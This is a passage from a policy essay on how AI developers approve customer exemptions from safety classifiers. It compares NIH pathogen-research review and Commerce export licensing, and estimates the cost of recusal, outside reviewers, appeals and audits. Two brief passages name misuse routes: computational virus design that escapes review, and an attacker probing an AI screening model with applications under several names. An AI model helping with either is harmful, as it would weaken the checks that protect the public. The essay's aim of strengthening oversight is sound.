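The new process has been slow to set up. The review body was due by 18 October 2026, but it is unclear whether the agencies met that deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept potentially dangerous projects on hold until the body existed and NIH had issued its own requirements. NIH's website still listed the pause in September, about 16 months after the executive order. Some of the paused projects may turn out to be safe and useful, but no one could approve them.

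The policy also leaves two gaps that matter for AI. It generally doesn't restrict purely computational research, so a laboratory could use an AI model to design a more dangerous virus without going to the review body, as long as it didn't plan to make the virus. The developer that exempted the laboratory from its classifiers might then be the only outsider to have considered the risk. Institutions without federal funding are also only encouraged to follow the policy and NIH's biosafety guidelines, so neither would require Marlow to have a committee if it took no federal money.

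### An export licence from seller to decision

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a laboratory abroad a fermenter, a tank that can grow microbes for vaccines or weapons. The manufacturer can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses these exports, to classify the product under the export rules. If the sale needs a licence, the manufacturer must apply to BIS and wait for a decision.

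The Bureau of Industry and Security examines the product, its intended use, the reliability of everyone involved in the sale and any available intelligence. The manufacturer may know the buyer well, but it has no vote on the license and may never see the intelligence. An AI developer that grants an exemption acts as both manufacturer and licensing agency, usually without access to intelligence reports.

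BIS tries to decide applications without referring them to other departments, but it may consult those departments. The departments of Defense, Energy and State take part in the main disputes. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, where they make recommendations and the chair decides. According to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*, the manufacturer may give information in person at an open session. On average, the chair rules within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations.

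A department that disagrees with the chair has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), the committee had 11 days to announce its decision, and a dissenting department then had another five days to appeal to a review board chaired by the Commerce Secretary. Only the head of the department could make this last appeal.

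Appeals by applicants can correct only wrong refusals, but in export licensing a department can also challenge an approval it considers dangerous. The officials who object don't work for the chair, so they risk less than a safeguards analyst who challenges an executive.

The process has its own conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department promotes American business, yet both committees sit within it and its secretary chairs the final board. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims defends the arrangement. It writes that the vast majority of the Operating Committee chair's recent decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair departed from the Defense Department's advice only when the facts or the rules did not support a denial. If this is right, the departments settled most of their differences before the chair had to choose. But the firm is in a business that serves exporters,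 and agreement among officials doesn't show that the exports were safe.

Resolving disagreements also takes time. The time limits above add up to 35 days from the deadline for recommendations to the final appeal, on top of the earlier review. By comparison, Anthropic aims to answer applicants to its lowest cyber tier in two days. Export licensing reviews may also exceed the official limits. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024) quotes a BIS official who blamed delays in semiconductor licences on more frequent disagreements between agencies. The government had recently issued complicated new rules on chips, and the other agencies needed time to absorb them. Rules on AI access change more often, so outside approvers could fall behind in the same way.

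### What a developer could copy, and the cost

Five features of these systems would suit an AI developer: recusal, outside members, written reasons, a separate route for appeals, and audits of a sample. The table uses invented figures to give a rough idea of the extra work for a developer that receives 10,000 applications a year and approves 8,000 of them.

| Feature | Extra work | Hours a year |
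|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A one-minute declaration for each application, and 15 minutes to reassign each of 200 | About 220 |
| Outside members | Two outsiders each spend 90 minutes on each of the 200 hardest cases | 600 |
| Written reasons | Five minutes for each approval | About 670 |
| Separate appeals | One hour for each of 500 appeals | 500 |
| Sample audit | Two hours for each of 300 files | 600 |

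The total is about 2,600 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs, which would cost about $520,000 at $200 an hour. Anthropic took in that much about every six minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so the expense is not a good reason for a company of that size to refuse. A start-up with ten employees would find it much harder to afford and might have to share a committee with other developers.

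Recusal is easy to require, but it does little alone because the remaining reviewers still work for the same company. A rule that counted owning the company's shares as a direct financial interest might leave no one to review applications. A sensible rule would exclude anyone with a personal stake in the particular customer, such as a commission, and rely on the outside members to counter the interest that all employees share.

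Those outsiders can't read all 10,000 applications. At 90 minutes per application, each would have more than eight years of full-time work every year. NIH's idea of delegated review would make the workload feasible. One employee could decide a routine case, and the outsiders would see only exceptions, very large approvals and the most dangerous tiers, which would take each of them about six hours a week. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, so the developer would probably have to pay them. The developer could appoint them for fixed terms that it can't cut short because of how they vote, so that it can't replace a strict outsider with a lenient one.

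Requiring a written reason makes the approver explain why this applicant needs this access, and gives an auditor something to check. But an approver in a hurry can paste the same sentence into thousands of files. More precise criteria would help. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a RAND working paper, recommends objective and transparent criteria for identifying dangerous gain-of-function research, and suggests that these could help both experts and AI systems with the reviews. A developer could likewise have a model check applications against its own criteria, which would save time on routine cases. But an attacker could learn what the model accepts by submitting several applications under different names.

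Of the five features, appeals would probably improve decisions most, provided that staff who oppose an approval can also appeal. Suppose Marlow's account team persuades an executive to approve an exemption that a safeguards analyst had refused. The analyst could appeal to the outside members, and Marlow wouldn't get access unless they upheld the approval. Unlike in Anthropic's process for reporting noncompliance, the analyst wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken a company policy. Some customers would wait longer, so the developer should set a deadline for the outside members and publish how often they miss it.

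The audit would catch some of what the other features miss, as the previous section explained. If the auditors also checked a sample of accounts without exemptions, as the pathogen policy allows for research projects, the developer would need extra hours for that work.

### Whether government should approve

Several published proposals would give part of the decision to a party other than the developer or the government. Feldman and colleagues would have research institutions vouch for their own scientists, and *BioTIER* also relies on institutional oversight. Microsoft lets a nonprofit's expert committee decide who gets its hazardous research data.

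Institutions know their scientists far better than a developer could, but they also want the research to go ahead. A developer that relies on an institution should at least ask whether the institution has a committee with outside members and a recusal rule. Many universities already meet that condition because NIH requires it. A private company might have to set up a committee, and a small biotechnology firm could reasonably complain that the condition favours universities.

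Anthropic has accepted a larger role for government in reviewing applications for its highest cyber tier and in blocking unsafe releases. This is much less than asking officials to approve each customer's exemption, which could require thousands of decisions, compared with one to block a release.

The best argument for government approval is that officials have information that developers lack. An intelligence agency might know that an applicant's parent company buys equipment for a foreign weapons programme, while the developer sees only a genuine business. Officials also don't earn commissions. But they can be slow, and they have interests of their own, as the Commerce Department showed when it restored American organisations' access to Claude Mythos first.

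It would make more sense to involve officials only where their information is likely to change the decision. They could check applicants for the most dangerous tiers against intelligence, within a fixed time, and leave routine applications to the developer's reviewers. Government agencies also apply for access to these models, and an agency should have no part in approving its own application, just as a professor can't vote on their own experiment.
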